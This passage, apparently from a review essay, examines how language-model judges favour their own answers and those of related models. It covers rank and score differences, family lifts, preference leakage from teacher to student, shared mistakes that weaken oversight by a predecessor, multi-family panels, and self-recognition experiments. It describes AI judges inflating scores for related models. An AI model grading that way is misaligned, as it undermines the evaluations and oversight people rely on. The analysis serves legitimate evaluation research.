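Opus's rank difference of +0.97 has the opposite weakness. An answer that the other judges place 2nd can rise only one position, and Opus raised its own answers by nearly that much. Opus comes fourth in the table partly because its answers had so little room to rise. This limit also accounts for part of the mismatch between answer quality and rank difference, which Ansari and colleagues take as a sign that self-preference belongs to the individual judge.

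Opus's score difference is almost zero because it scored its own answers about as high as the other judges did. It can still rank its own answers higher than the other judges do if it gives its rivals' answers lower scores, or if its ranking doesn't match its scores.

GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them above 93.7% of the rivals. A judge that marks every answer strictly can easily produce both results. Suppose the other judges give Terra's answer 4.4 and its rivals an average of 4.2, while Terra gives its own answer 3.65 and the rivals 3.0. Terra's score difference is then −0.75, but it puts its own answer 0.65 points ahead of the rivals' average, while the other judges put it only 0.2 points ahead.

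The same pattern appears in a second panel, where researchers corrected for strictness. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, had nine models carry out 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI service. Three models marked the work from 1 to 10, and two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, had also produced some of it. The measure is a difference between two gaps:

excess = (judge's mark for itself − its mark for the rest) − (the same gap in the other judges' marks)

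GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own work 7.90, about 0.2 less than the other two judges gave it. But it scored the other eight models about a full point lower than they did, so its excess, the difference between those two gaps, was +0.83. Grok 4.5's was +0.11. Sol was the only judge to rank itself first, and it gave Claude Opus 5 a 6.40, while the other two gave it 8.15 and 8.29.

Sol may apply a stricter standard that suits its own work. The three judges flagged overclaiming in 33% of their assessments of Opus and 6% of those of Sol, so a judge that penalises overclaiming heavily would give Opus's work lower scores regardless of which model wrote it. No scientist graded the work. Brueckner and colleagues all work for K-Dense, the company behind the service, but K-Dense did not help develop any of the nine models.

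Human ratings allow a more direct correction. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models judge 5,364 answers by the same nine models, each of which three trained people had also rated. In outline, they fitted this equation to the marks:

mark = judge's usual level + slope × human rating + bonus for own text

The usual level measures how strict a judge is, and the slope measures how closely its marks follow human ratings of quality. The bonus was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models and negative for Llama 3 8B. It was small, but so were the differences between the models. Most average marks fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a bonus of about 0.02 was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bonus can still include preferences that people don't share, such as a preference for long answers.

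### Consultations, rubrics and named authors

Ansari and colleagues also had the eight models play the doctor in 200 cases from clinical teaching materials, with Mistral Small 3.1 as the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average rank difference was between +0.53 and +0.62, about half the difference for the written answers. It showed no clear trend with conversation length.

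These conversations provide better evidence about Qwen 3.5 122B. After two turns, its conversations were the best in the panel, so ranking at random would have placed them lower than the other judges did. Qwen instead ranked them 0.62 positions higher than the other judges did, a rank difference of +0.62. By eight turns it had fallen to last place and its share of wins had dropped from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its rank difference was still +0.41. Opus's share of wins rose from 51.6% to 88.4%, but it ranked its own conversations lower than the other judges did at every length. The share of wins followed the quality of the conversations much more closely than the rank difference did.

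Removing the five criteria made little difference. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the clinical questions on overall quality alone, the rank difference was +1.26, and the two sets of rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs. More detailed criteria may still help when a judge gives marks instead of ranks. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded their own and each other's answers with marks anchored to a rubric. Both gave Sonnet's answers a slightly higher average, by 0.012 in Luna's marks and 0.003 in Sonnet's, so neither model favoured itself. The test covered only two models, so the result may not hold for others.

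Benchmark designers often hide the names of the models that wrote the answers to prevent favouritism. To test this, Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer to 200 of the questions with the model that had written it. The average rank difference fell from +1.24 to +1.15. The drop of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15) is about 8% of the effect, and after a correction for testing eight judges it was clear only for Opus. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce self-preference here, although *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* shows that merely labelling a text as the judge's own can shift the text's score. Ansari and colleagues think that the judges respond to style, formatting or habits of reasoning. The result fits that view, but it also fits self-recognition, because a judge that recognised its own style would not need a label.

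### A shared taste for model-written text

A judge may favour its own text because it favours text by language models in general. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models to choose between two products, papers or films. In each pair, a person wrote one text and a model wrote the other, and both described the same item. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each served as both writer and judge. The study used 109 product descriptions, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plots, and every pair appeared in both orders.

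The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 89% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. For abstracts, the rates were 78% for the models and 61% for people, and for film summaries they were 70% and 58%. GPT-3.5's film summaries were the exception, with the models choosing them 56% of the time and people 57%. Laurito and colleagues treat the human rate as a rough upper limit on how often the model's text really is better, and count any preference above it as bias. That limit is uncertain because it rests on the choices of only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text.

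The texts in a pair also did not always contain the same information. For the products, GPT-4 extracted a list of features from the human description, and the models wrote from that list. For the films, the models had only the title and year, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

A preference for model text could be a taste that all models share or a taste for one's own. If all five models choose GPT-4's descriptions 85% of the time, GPT-4 has no special liking for its own writing. If GPT-4 chooses them 95% of the time and the others 75%, it may have one, or it may just choose model-written text more often whoever wrote it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated these possibilities by rebuilding the three grids from Laurito and colleagues' public data, a total of 21,828 valid choices, and fitting this model to each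 cell:

share choosing the model's text = baseline + author effect + judge effect + own-model premium

The author effect is how much judges in general favor a model's text, and the judge effect is how often a judge chooses any model's text. The self-preference premium applies only on the diagonal, where each model judges its own text. Each author and each judge appears there exactly once, so their effects cancel out, and the premium equals the mean of the five diagonal cells minus the mean of the other twenty.

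For products, the means were 0.788 and 0.775, a premium of +0.013. The premium was −0.010 for abstracts and +0.054 for films. For all three together it was +0.019, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.046. To see how easily chance could produce a combined premium of that size, Żatuchin reassigned the judges' names in all 120 possible ways. The premium was at least as large in 17 of them. A one-sided test puts its upper bound at 0.042, about four percentage points.

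All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Only 4 of the 15 rows show a model favouring its own text more than the other four models did. Żatuchin concludes that the models share this preference, and accepts the original finding that models favour model-written text.

Position bias could have hidden a premium in individual cells. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position for 72% of the products it had described, while the other judges did so for an average of 26% when they read Llama's descriptions. Because every pair appeared in both orders, choosing by position pulled Llama's share for its own text towards one half, from 0.83 to 0.63. Across the four rows Żatuchin could check, position decided 42% of items on the diagonal and 41% elsewhere, so it did not hide a premium overall.

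The film results were the least stable. In repeated runs, the share of GPT-4 summaries that GPT-3.5 preferred to the human ones rose from 0.54 to 0.70 as its invalid answers rose from 22 to 142. A standard regression that treats every choice as independent does not account for such swings and makes the film premium look highly significant, so Żatuchin tested whole cells instead.

Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question of a shared taste is relevant to this business. Anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts.

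### Why one panel shows a large effect and the other does not

Converting Ansari and colleagues' result to a win rate makes it comparable with Żatuchin's. In a list of eight, moving up one position means beating one more of seven rivals, so their average of 1.22 positions is 1.22 / 7, or about 17 percentage points more wins than the other judges would give. Żatuchin's estimate is 2 percentage points, with an upper bound of 4.

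Low statistical power can't account for a gap this wide. Żatuchin's pooled test had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium, so it would almost certainly have detected one of 17 points, though it could easily have missed one of two or three. More choices by the same five models would help little, because the cells vary for reasons other than sampling. For a future study of one kind of text, Żatuchin estimates that increasing the choices per cell from 200 to 3,000 would raise the chance of detecting a five-point premium from 66% to 85%, and that using eight models with 200 choices per cell would work as well.

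The choice of models also limits how far the clinical average generalises. Ansari and colleagues' interval of 1.18 to 1.26 positions applies to new questions put to the same eight judges. Treating those judges as a sample of all models widens the interval to roughly 0.5 to 2.0, because the judges differ from one another. The wider interval still excludes zero, but a panel without GPT-5.6 could show a much smaller effect.

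Laurito and colleagues have judges choose between model text and human text, and a shared preference for model text decides many of the choices. But in the clinical panel all eight answers come from models, so that preference gives none of them an advantage. The answers were also close in quality. Five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, so even a slight preference for one answer could move it above several others.

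A clinical answer also includes the model's opinion about what to do, so a model that considers one drug the best choice will recommend it when answering and reward the same recommendation when judging. This is less of a problem with product descriptions, because both texts describe the same features. Żatuchin offers a similar explanation for the 15-point own-model premium in a four-model grid that Tan and colleagues published in 2024. In that experiment, models answered questions after reading one passage from a search and one written by a model. A model's own passage repeats what the model already believes, so the model may prefer that passage because it agrees with the content.

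The evidence on text length is mixed, although longer texts give a judge more style and reasoning to respond to. Clinical answers ranked 1.31 positions higher with each doubling in length. Models showed weaker self-preference when their clinical answers were longer than usual, but stronger self-preference when their consultations were. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that most of their nine models favoured their own output more on open-ended questions than on summaries. They caution that the summary collections are older, and that training on them may have taught the models to prefer other authors' summaries.

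The effect of the models' age is harder to separate from that of the task. Laurito and colleagues' five models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin limits the conclusion to those models, while the clinical panel used models from 2026. Newer models may prefer their own writing more strongly, but age alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* were about as new as the clinical panel and their apparent self-preference disappeared under controls. Having the clinical panel's eight models choose from the product descriptions would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

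## Preference for answers from related models

Benchmark designers can stop a model from grading its own answers by using a different judge, but the judge may be related to the model it grades. The two may be siblings, which are different sizes or versions from one developer's line, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. One may be a student of the other, which means it was trained on text the other generated. A successor may also reuse its predecessor's components or training data. A predecessor judging its successor could be related to it in all of these ways, so studies of related models come closer to that situation than studies of self-preference do. However, the judges in these studies grade the quality or correctness of answers, not whether a related model behaved safely.

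To measure a judge's preference for related models, researchers have to leave out the judge's own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, but one of those two answers was always the judge's own.

### Four families judging one another

*Who Judges Matters* covers only preference for answers from other models in the judge's family, since no judge scored its own text. The researchers used four families of models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. The families answered 194 prompts from three collections of chatbot requests. For each prompt, a judge from each family compared all six pairs of answers in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. If the winner changed with the order, each answer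 got half a win.

The researchers then computed the share of wins that each judge gave each family. That share has three parts:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

Here b(c) is how far above or below average the whole panel rates family c's answers, and g(j, c) is the extra support those answers get from judge j. The equation needs no term for a judge's overall generosity because every comparison has exactly one winner, so a judge's four shares always add up to 2.

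An obvious way to look for favouritism is to read across a judge's row and compare its support for its own family, f, with its average support for the other three:

row difference = P(f, f) − [2 − P(f, f)] / 3 = 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)]

Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 62.0% and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, a difference of 16.0 percentage points. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%, a difference of −0.4 points. These row differences are not enough to show that Qwen's judge is heavily biased and Yi's is fair, because they still include b(f), the quality of the family's answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's were the weakest. Across the four families, the row difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

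Reading down a column keeps the answers the same and changes the judge:

column difference = P(f, f) − average of the other judges' P(j, f) = 4/3 × g(f, f)

Answer quality cancels out because b(f) appears in every cell of the column. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% of wins and Yi's answers 42.1%, and each family's own judge gave its answers 7.6 points more. Answer quality had raised Qwen's row difference by 8.4 points and lowered Yi's by 8.0.

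| Family | Wins from its own family's judge | Wins from the other three judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The lifts are calculated from unrounded shares and average 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Like the rank difference in the clinical panel, the lift overstates how much each judge favours its relatives. Here it does so by a factor of 4/3, so the average lift corresponds to about 5 points of extra support from each judge.

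The lift could still be fair if each judge were better than unrelated judges at recognizing the strengths of its relatives' answers. To check this, the researchers had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Two annotators agreed on a verdict for 266 pairs, and adding those verdicts to a regression did not weaken the family effect (the coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382). But the two annotators agreed only moderately, so the check could have missed small differences in quality.

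Much of the effect is associated with how probable the judge finds the wording. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a related model's answer as to each token of an unrelated model's. In a regression that controlled for quality, style and length, an answer's odds of winning were about 1.35 times as high if it came from the judge's own family. When the researchers also controlled for likelihood, the family coefficient shrank by 61%, which leaves a multiplier of about 1.12. They don't interpret the 61% as the share of the effect that likelihood causes, since a common cause could make a related model's text both more probable and more highly rated.

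Position bias probably hides some of the preference. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of all comparisons and in 78.8% of those that Gemma judged. Comparisons where the winner changed count as ties and add nothing to the lift. A judge with a fixed but noisy preference would reverse itself at most half the time, so Gemma must often have chosen by position. The lift was 21.1 points among comparisons with a stable winner, but Qwen's judge supplied far more of these than Gemma's, so this figure is not an estimate of the overall lift corrected for position bias. The main result, an average lift of 6.7 points, falls to 3.7 without Qwen's judge, while removing any other judge leaves it between 7.1 and 9.1.

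The choice of judges can also change which candidate wins. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel, which had one judge from each family, in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of these changes are due to favouritism. A panel of only Gemma judges disagreed with the balanced panel 58.3% of the time, mostly because of position bias, and dropping one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

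### Siblings' marks against human ratings

In their regression on human ratings, Spiliopoulou and colleagues also estimated a separate bonus for text by other models in the judge's family. The Claude and GPT judges gave these models higher marks than the human ratings predicted, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, favoured two of its predecessors, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude v2. Because the regression estimates one bonus for each family, it doesn't show whether the older Claude models favoured the newer one as much.

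The family bonus hardly changed when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length, or when they replaced the human ratings with the average scores of judges from other families. Like the bonus for a judge's own text, it may partly reflect preferences that models in the family share but people don't. It is hard to say why two families showed the bias and two did not, because the four companies' models also differ in strength and each family had only two or three models.

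Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, tested siblings on answers with almost no style. Five models filled in the missing word or short term in 3,800 sentences from German medical flashcards. Those five and four others then marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with the flashcard's own answer in view. For each judge and each sibling, the researchers computed:

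sibling lift = share the judge marked correct − average share that judges from other families marked correct

In five of the six pairs of related models, the judge marked the other model's answers correct more often than unrelated judges did, by 4.00 to 11.54 points. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which marked Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct 6.17 points less often. In three of the six pairs, the judge was newer than the model it graded, such as GPT-5.4 Mini grading GPT-5 Nano, and in none was the judge older.

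A lenient judge would have a positive lift for every model, related or not, because the measure doesn't correct for leniency. Philipp and colleagues point out that the judges being compared mark identical answers, which rules out differences in the answers but not in the judges' standards. Ten physicians also marked answers from the same set, but the lifts compare judges with other judges, not with the physicians. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians nearly as well as a typical physician agreed with the others. Some of its positive lift for its sibling may reflect this accuracy, because several of the outside judges it was compared with were much less reliable.

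### Yes/no criteria

If a judge's overall impression makes room for favouritism, a list of narrow yes/no questions might leave less. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve models from five families. For IFEval, each criterion was one of the instructions that a program can check. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the code had to pass. The judge had to say whether an output met the criterion, and the researchers counted how often it passed outputs that had failed:

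family ratio = false passes for relatives' failures / false passes for unrelated models' failures

Both parts of the ratio are rates, and the numerator excludes the judge's own outputs. A judge that wrongly passes 15% of failed outputs from related models and 10% of those from unrelated models has a ratio of 1.5. Unlike Philipp and colleagues' measure, the ratio accounts for a judge's general leniency, because it divides by the rate for unrelated models. The table gives the ratio for the largest models in each family and includes a third task, HealthBench, which tests medical conversations.

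| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.50 | 8.95 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Judges still favored related models when grading with yes/no criteria, even when a program could check every criterion. The preference was slight on IFEval, where the ratio was clearly above 1 for only three of the twelve judges, but on LiveCodeBench it was clearly above 1 for eleven. Pombal and colleagues also compared formats on IFEval and found much more self-preference in pairwise comparisons than with yes/no criteria. Asking for a single overall score led to about as little self-preference as the criteria did.

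The very large ratios for the two OpenAI models need careful interpretation. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the code criteria, so its false passes were rare, and a ratio of two small rates can be large even when the difference between them is small. The only related model in the study was gpt-oss-120B, which codes well, so its faulty code may look nearly right to any judge. Pombal and colleagues checked for this by grouping outputs by how hard all the judges found them to evaluate. Within the two hardest groups, GPT-5's ratio for its own code stayed around 14, but gpt-oss-120B's fell from 5.97 to between 1 and 2. They ran this check only on the judges' own code, not on code from related models.

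HealthBench has no answer key, so the reference was a majority vote of five large models, one from each family. Pombal and colleagues report that Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models, particularly the smallest, Gemma 3 4B. However, several judges from other families overrated Gemma 3 4B by similar amounts. The two larger Gemma judges overrated it by 3.1 and 4.4 points on a 100-point scale, both Llama judges by about 3.2, and two Qwen judges by more than 4. Gemma 3 4B did favour related models, overrating the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, while no other judge overrated either of them by as much as one point.

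### Students trained on a judge's output

Developers often train a model on answers that a stronger model wrote, because this is cheaper than paying people to write them. They may then use the same strong model to grade the trained model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether such a judge favours the model trained on its answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without assistant training, because that training might already have included another model's answers.

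The three copies of each model then competed in pairs on two sets of chatbot requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. For one student, let x be the win rate it gets from its own teacher and y the win rate it gets from the rival's teacher. Li and colleagues' preference leakage score simplifies to:

score = average over the two students of (x − y) / (x + y)

If GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% of the time when Gemini is, its score is the difference divided by the sum, 20 / 100, or 20%. Like the column difference in *Who Judges Matters*, this score compares two judges on the same student, so a better student does not raise it by itself.

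| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Four of the six scores are large, and all four involve Gemini. The score doesn't identify which judge is responsible, because in a head-to-head contest one student's win is the other's loss. If GPT-4o's and Gemini's results for the first student differ by 20 points, their results for the second also differ by 20 points. Gemini may favour its own student, GPT-4o may favour its own, or both may. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that these judges are fair. If both favour similar answers, each will rate the other's student about as highly as its own.

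Li and colleagues found that the bias was strongest toward the smallest student models they tested. They suggest that a small model mainly picks up recurring features of its training data, such as format, while a larger one learns more of the content. The bias also grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge rather than from people or other models.

In these experiments, the judge itself wrote the training data. Li and colleagues also define two looser relations, in which the judge and the model that wrote the data belong to the same family, or one inherits from the other. A model inherits from another if it is a fine-tuned version of that model or was trained on its output. Suppose GPT-4o writes a set of answers, and a developer uses them to train both a judge and a student. The judge wrote none of the student's training data, but both have learned GPT-4o's habits,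 so the judge may reward those habits in the student's answers. The judge's own habits can also reach the student if the model that wrote the data inherited them from the judge. The bias was stronger when the judge was more closely related to the model that wrote the data.

An older model that helps write its successor's training data is in the same position as the judges in Li and colleagues' main experiment. However, the students in that experiment were much smaller than their teachers, whereas a successor is usually more capable than its predecessor. If small students absorb style most readily, the older model's preference for its successor's answers could be weaker.

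### An older model and its actual successors

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models that handle both images and text, including a real predecessor and two of its successors. Each model wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored every model's captions. The researchers first rescaled each judge's average scores for the twelve models, so that strict and lenient judges had the same mean and spread. They then rescaled the twelve judges' scores for each caption-writing model in the same way. The result shows how many standard deviations a judge's rescaled score for a model is above or below the panel's average.

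LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, scored captions from its successors LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations higher than the panel's average, respectively. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and its connector, the component that passes image information to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a version of LLaVA-NeXT. Koyama and colleagues think this overlap is the likely cause of the higher scores.

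These are single values from one unusual judge. LLaVA-1.5 also scored Qwen2.5-VL 3.25 standard deviations below the panel, close to the lowest value possible with twelve judges. The first rescaling gives every judge the same mean, so if a judge scores some authors very low, its scores for others must be higher, which may partly explain the successors' gains. A difference of 1.40 standard deviations can also be small in the original marks if the other judges nearly agree about an author.

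Some models with no official connection favoured each other too. Among four models built on Qwen's language models, 9 of the 12 judgments of one another were above the panel's average. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, although they come from different companies. They may have learned from overlapping data, but neither company has disclosed enough about its training for anyone to check.

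### Shared mistakes

A judge can also overrate a relative because both believe the same false thing. The German medical answers were too short to have much style, so shared beliefs are a plausible reason for a positive lift there. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ignored family names and measured how similarly two models answer multiple-choice questions:

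similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. For two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for matching correct answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 for matching wrong ones, or about 65%. If the models agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. Goel and colleagues use the models' probabilities for each option rather than only their final choices, so that a near tie doesn't count as full disagreement.

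Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the answering models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was lowest when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

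Goel and colleagues call this an affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But without an answer key, a judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues' test, which uses substitutes that reach the same wrong answer, could also separate these shared mistakes from favouritism among related models. The distinction matters to anyone relying on an older model to find a newer one's faults, because rewriting the answers in a neutral style might reduce favouritism but would leave a shared mistake in place.

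Shared blind spots should also make a model worse at correcting a related model's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions along with a misleading cue, such as a claim that experts or most people favour a certain option. A second model, the auditor, then read the first model's reasoning and answer and gave its own answer. The table shows the share of correct final answers for each kind of cue. A distraction is an irrelevant remark, and in the last column the user states a preference for an option.

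| First model and auditor | Majority | Experts | Distraction | User's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no auditor | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, audited by Qwen2.5-72B | 83.5% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, audited by GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that auditing within a family is not enough, but their results support this only weakly. GPT-4o did better than the Qwen auditor on three cues and worse on the fourth, and the two auditors were not correcting the same model. Their averages over the four cues differ by less than two points, with each figure based on 200 questions. Four other outside auditors, from DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, all had lower averages than the Qwen auditor. In this experiment, being different from the first model did not make an auditor good. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose behaviour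 differed most from the others', had the lowest average, at 60.5%, while GPT-4o behaved about as much like the Qwen models as members of one family behave like each other.

### Panels drawn from several families

Using judges from several families dilutes the preference of any one of them. In a panel of four judges with equal votes, a judge that adds 8 points to its own family's score raises that family's average by 2. If every candidate has one relative on the panel, these gains only partly offset each other. In *Who Judges Matters*, adding the Gemma judge to the other three in the balanced panel raised Gemma's average by 2.1 points, while adding the Llama judge to the other three raised Llama's by 0.9. A candidate with no relative on the panel gets no such gain. Small differences can matter, since the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of one AlpacaEval leaderboard was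 1.09 points.

Direct tests of panels have mostly measured preference for the members' own text. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges, the largest from each of their model families. On LiveCodeBench, the vote reduced the ratio for GPT-5's own code from 20.15 to 4.18. On IFEval, it made no clear difference for any single member. Koyama and colleagues combined five caption judges in a weighted average. The members scored their own captions between 1.05 and 3.03 standard deviations above the panel, while the combined scores for those captions ranged from −0.90 to 0.67. Compared with GPT-4o alone, the combination agreed slightly better with human ratings on one collection of captions and slightly worse on another.

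It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from using judges from different families. Pombal and colleagues analyzed 2,497 possible committees and credit the judges' accuracy more than the number of families. However, their analysis predicts the average of the members' separate bias ratios, not the bias of their combined vote. That average was also higher in committees with more accurate members, which doesn't support the idea that accurate judges reduce it.

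A vote also can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all twelve models' outputs had failed, so any "yes" verdict was an error. If the five judges' errors were independent, they would agree on which failures to pass only by chance, which scores 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even across developers, so a panel of strong judges from five companies may provide far fewer than five independent opinions.

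## Whether models recognise their own text, and whether recognition drives preference

A judge can favour its own answers, or a related model's, without identifying who wrote them, but recognition could strengthen the preference. If it does, any training that happens to make a model better at identifying its own text would also make it a more biased judge. Researchers have tested recognition by asking models which text they wrote, and its effect on preference by training them to answer correctly and checking whether their preferences change.

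### Recognising news summaries

Panickssery and colleagues used 2,000 news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, each with a human-written summary. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also summarised the articles, in one sentence for XSUM and three or four short lines for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers standardised capitals and punctuation and removed bullet points so that formatting would not reveal the author.

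Each model was then given an article with two summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. It had to pick the summary it had written in one prompt and the summary it preferred in another. The recognition score, like the preference score, is the model's average confidence in choosing its own summary over both orders of the two summaries, so 0.5 is chance.

GPT-4 scored 0.672 on XSUM and 0.747 on CNN/DailyMail, an average of 0.71. The paper's headline figure for GPT-4 is 73.5% accuracy, which probably counts correct choices instead of averaging confidence. Counting correct choices, with half a point wherever the choice changed with the order, gives 74%. On the same datasets, GPT-3.5 scored 0.535 and 0.481, and Llama 2 scored 0.514 and 0.505, so neither did much better than chance.

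All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human-written ones, so the averages overstate how well GPT-4 could tell its summaries from other models'. The two weaker models had trouble telling their summaries from those of stronger models. GPT-3.5 did poorly against GPT-4, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from either GPT model's. Llama 2's result is weak evidence about whether it can recognise its own text, though, because swapping the order of the summaries changed its choice on 83% of XSUM pairs and virtually all CNN/DailyMail pairs.

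When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 showed any real ability to recognise its own. But its average confidence that it was the author stayed below 0.2 for every source, including its own summaries, while Llama 2's was about 0.72 regardless of source.

### Training models to recognise their own text

To see whether preference follows recognition, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries labelled to show which one the model had written. They used 2, 10 or 500 examples from one of two collections and tested the models on both. As controls, they trained other copies to choose the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, always answer "1", or answer at random. The table shows some of GPT-3.5's scores after training and testing on CNN/DailyMail.

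| What GPT-3.5 learned to choose | Recognition score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Its own summary, 2 examples | 0.497 | 0.423 |
| Its own summary, 10 examples | 0.587 | 0.487 |
| Its own summary, 500 examples | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| The more readable summary | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| The longer summary | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.176 | 0.171 |
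| Always "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Recognition and preference scores rise and fall together, almost linearly. The effect of training also carried over between datasets. After training on 500 examples from XSUM, GPT-3.5 scored 0.738 for recognition and 0.750 for preference on CNN/DailyMail. Panickssery and colleagues take this as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, though they acknowledge that the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

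Llama 2 fits the pattern less well. The paper reports that both models passed 90% accuracy after 500 examples, but Llama 2's recognition scores after that much training ranged from 0.454 to 0.793. One copy trained to choose longer summaries scored 0.535 for recognition and 0.804 for preference, far from the line.

### What the control tasks imply

The control tasks were meant to test whether fine-tuning of any kind would distort the results. The copies trained on length, vowels and readability showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as those trained on recognition. This could support the claim that recognition drives preference, since the two changed together even when the training had nothing to do with authorship.

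But the controls also suggest a simpler explanation. Training GPT-3.5 to choose longer summaries should not teach it to attribute its own summaries to others, yet its recognition score fell to 0.169. The model may have kept choosing the longer summary whatever the question was, and the longer one was usually by someone else. The copy trained on vowels had almost the same scores, which fits this explanation because longer summaries contain more vowels. Every prompt contains an article and two summaries, and the answer is always "1" or "2", so a model could easily choose the same way for different questions.

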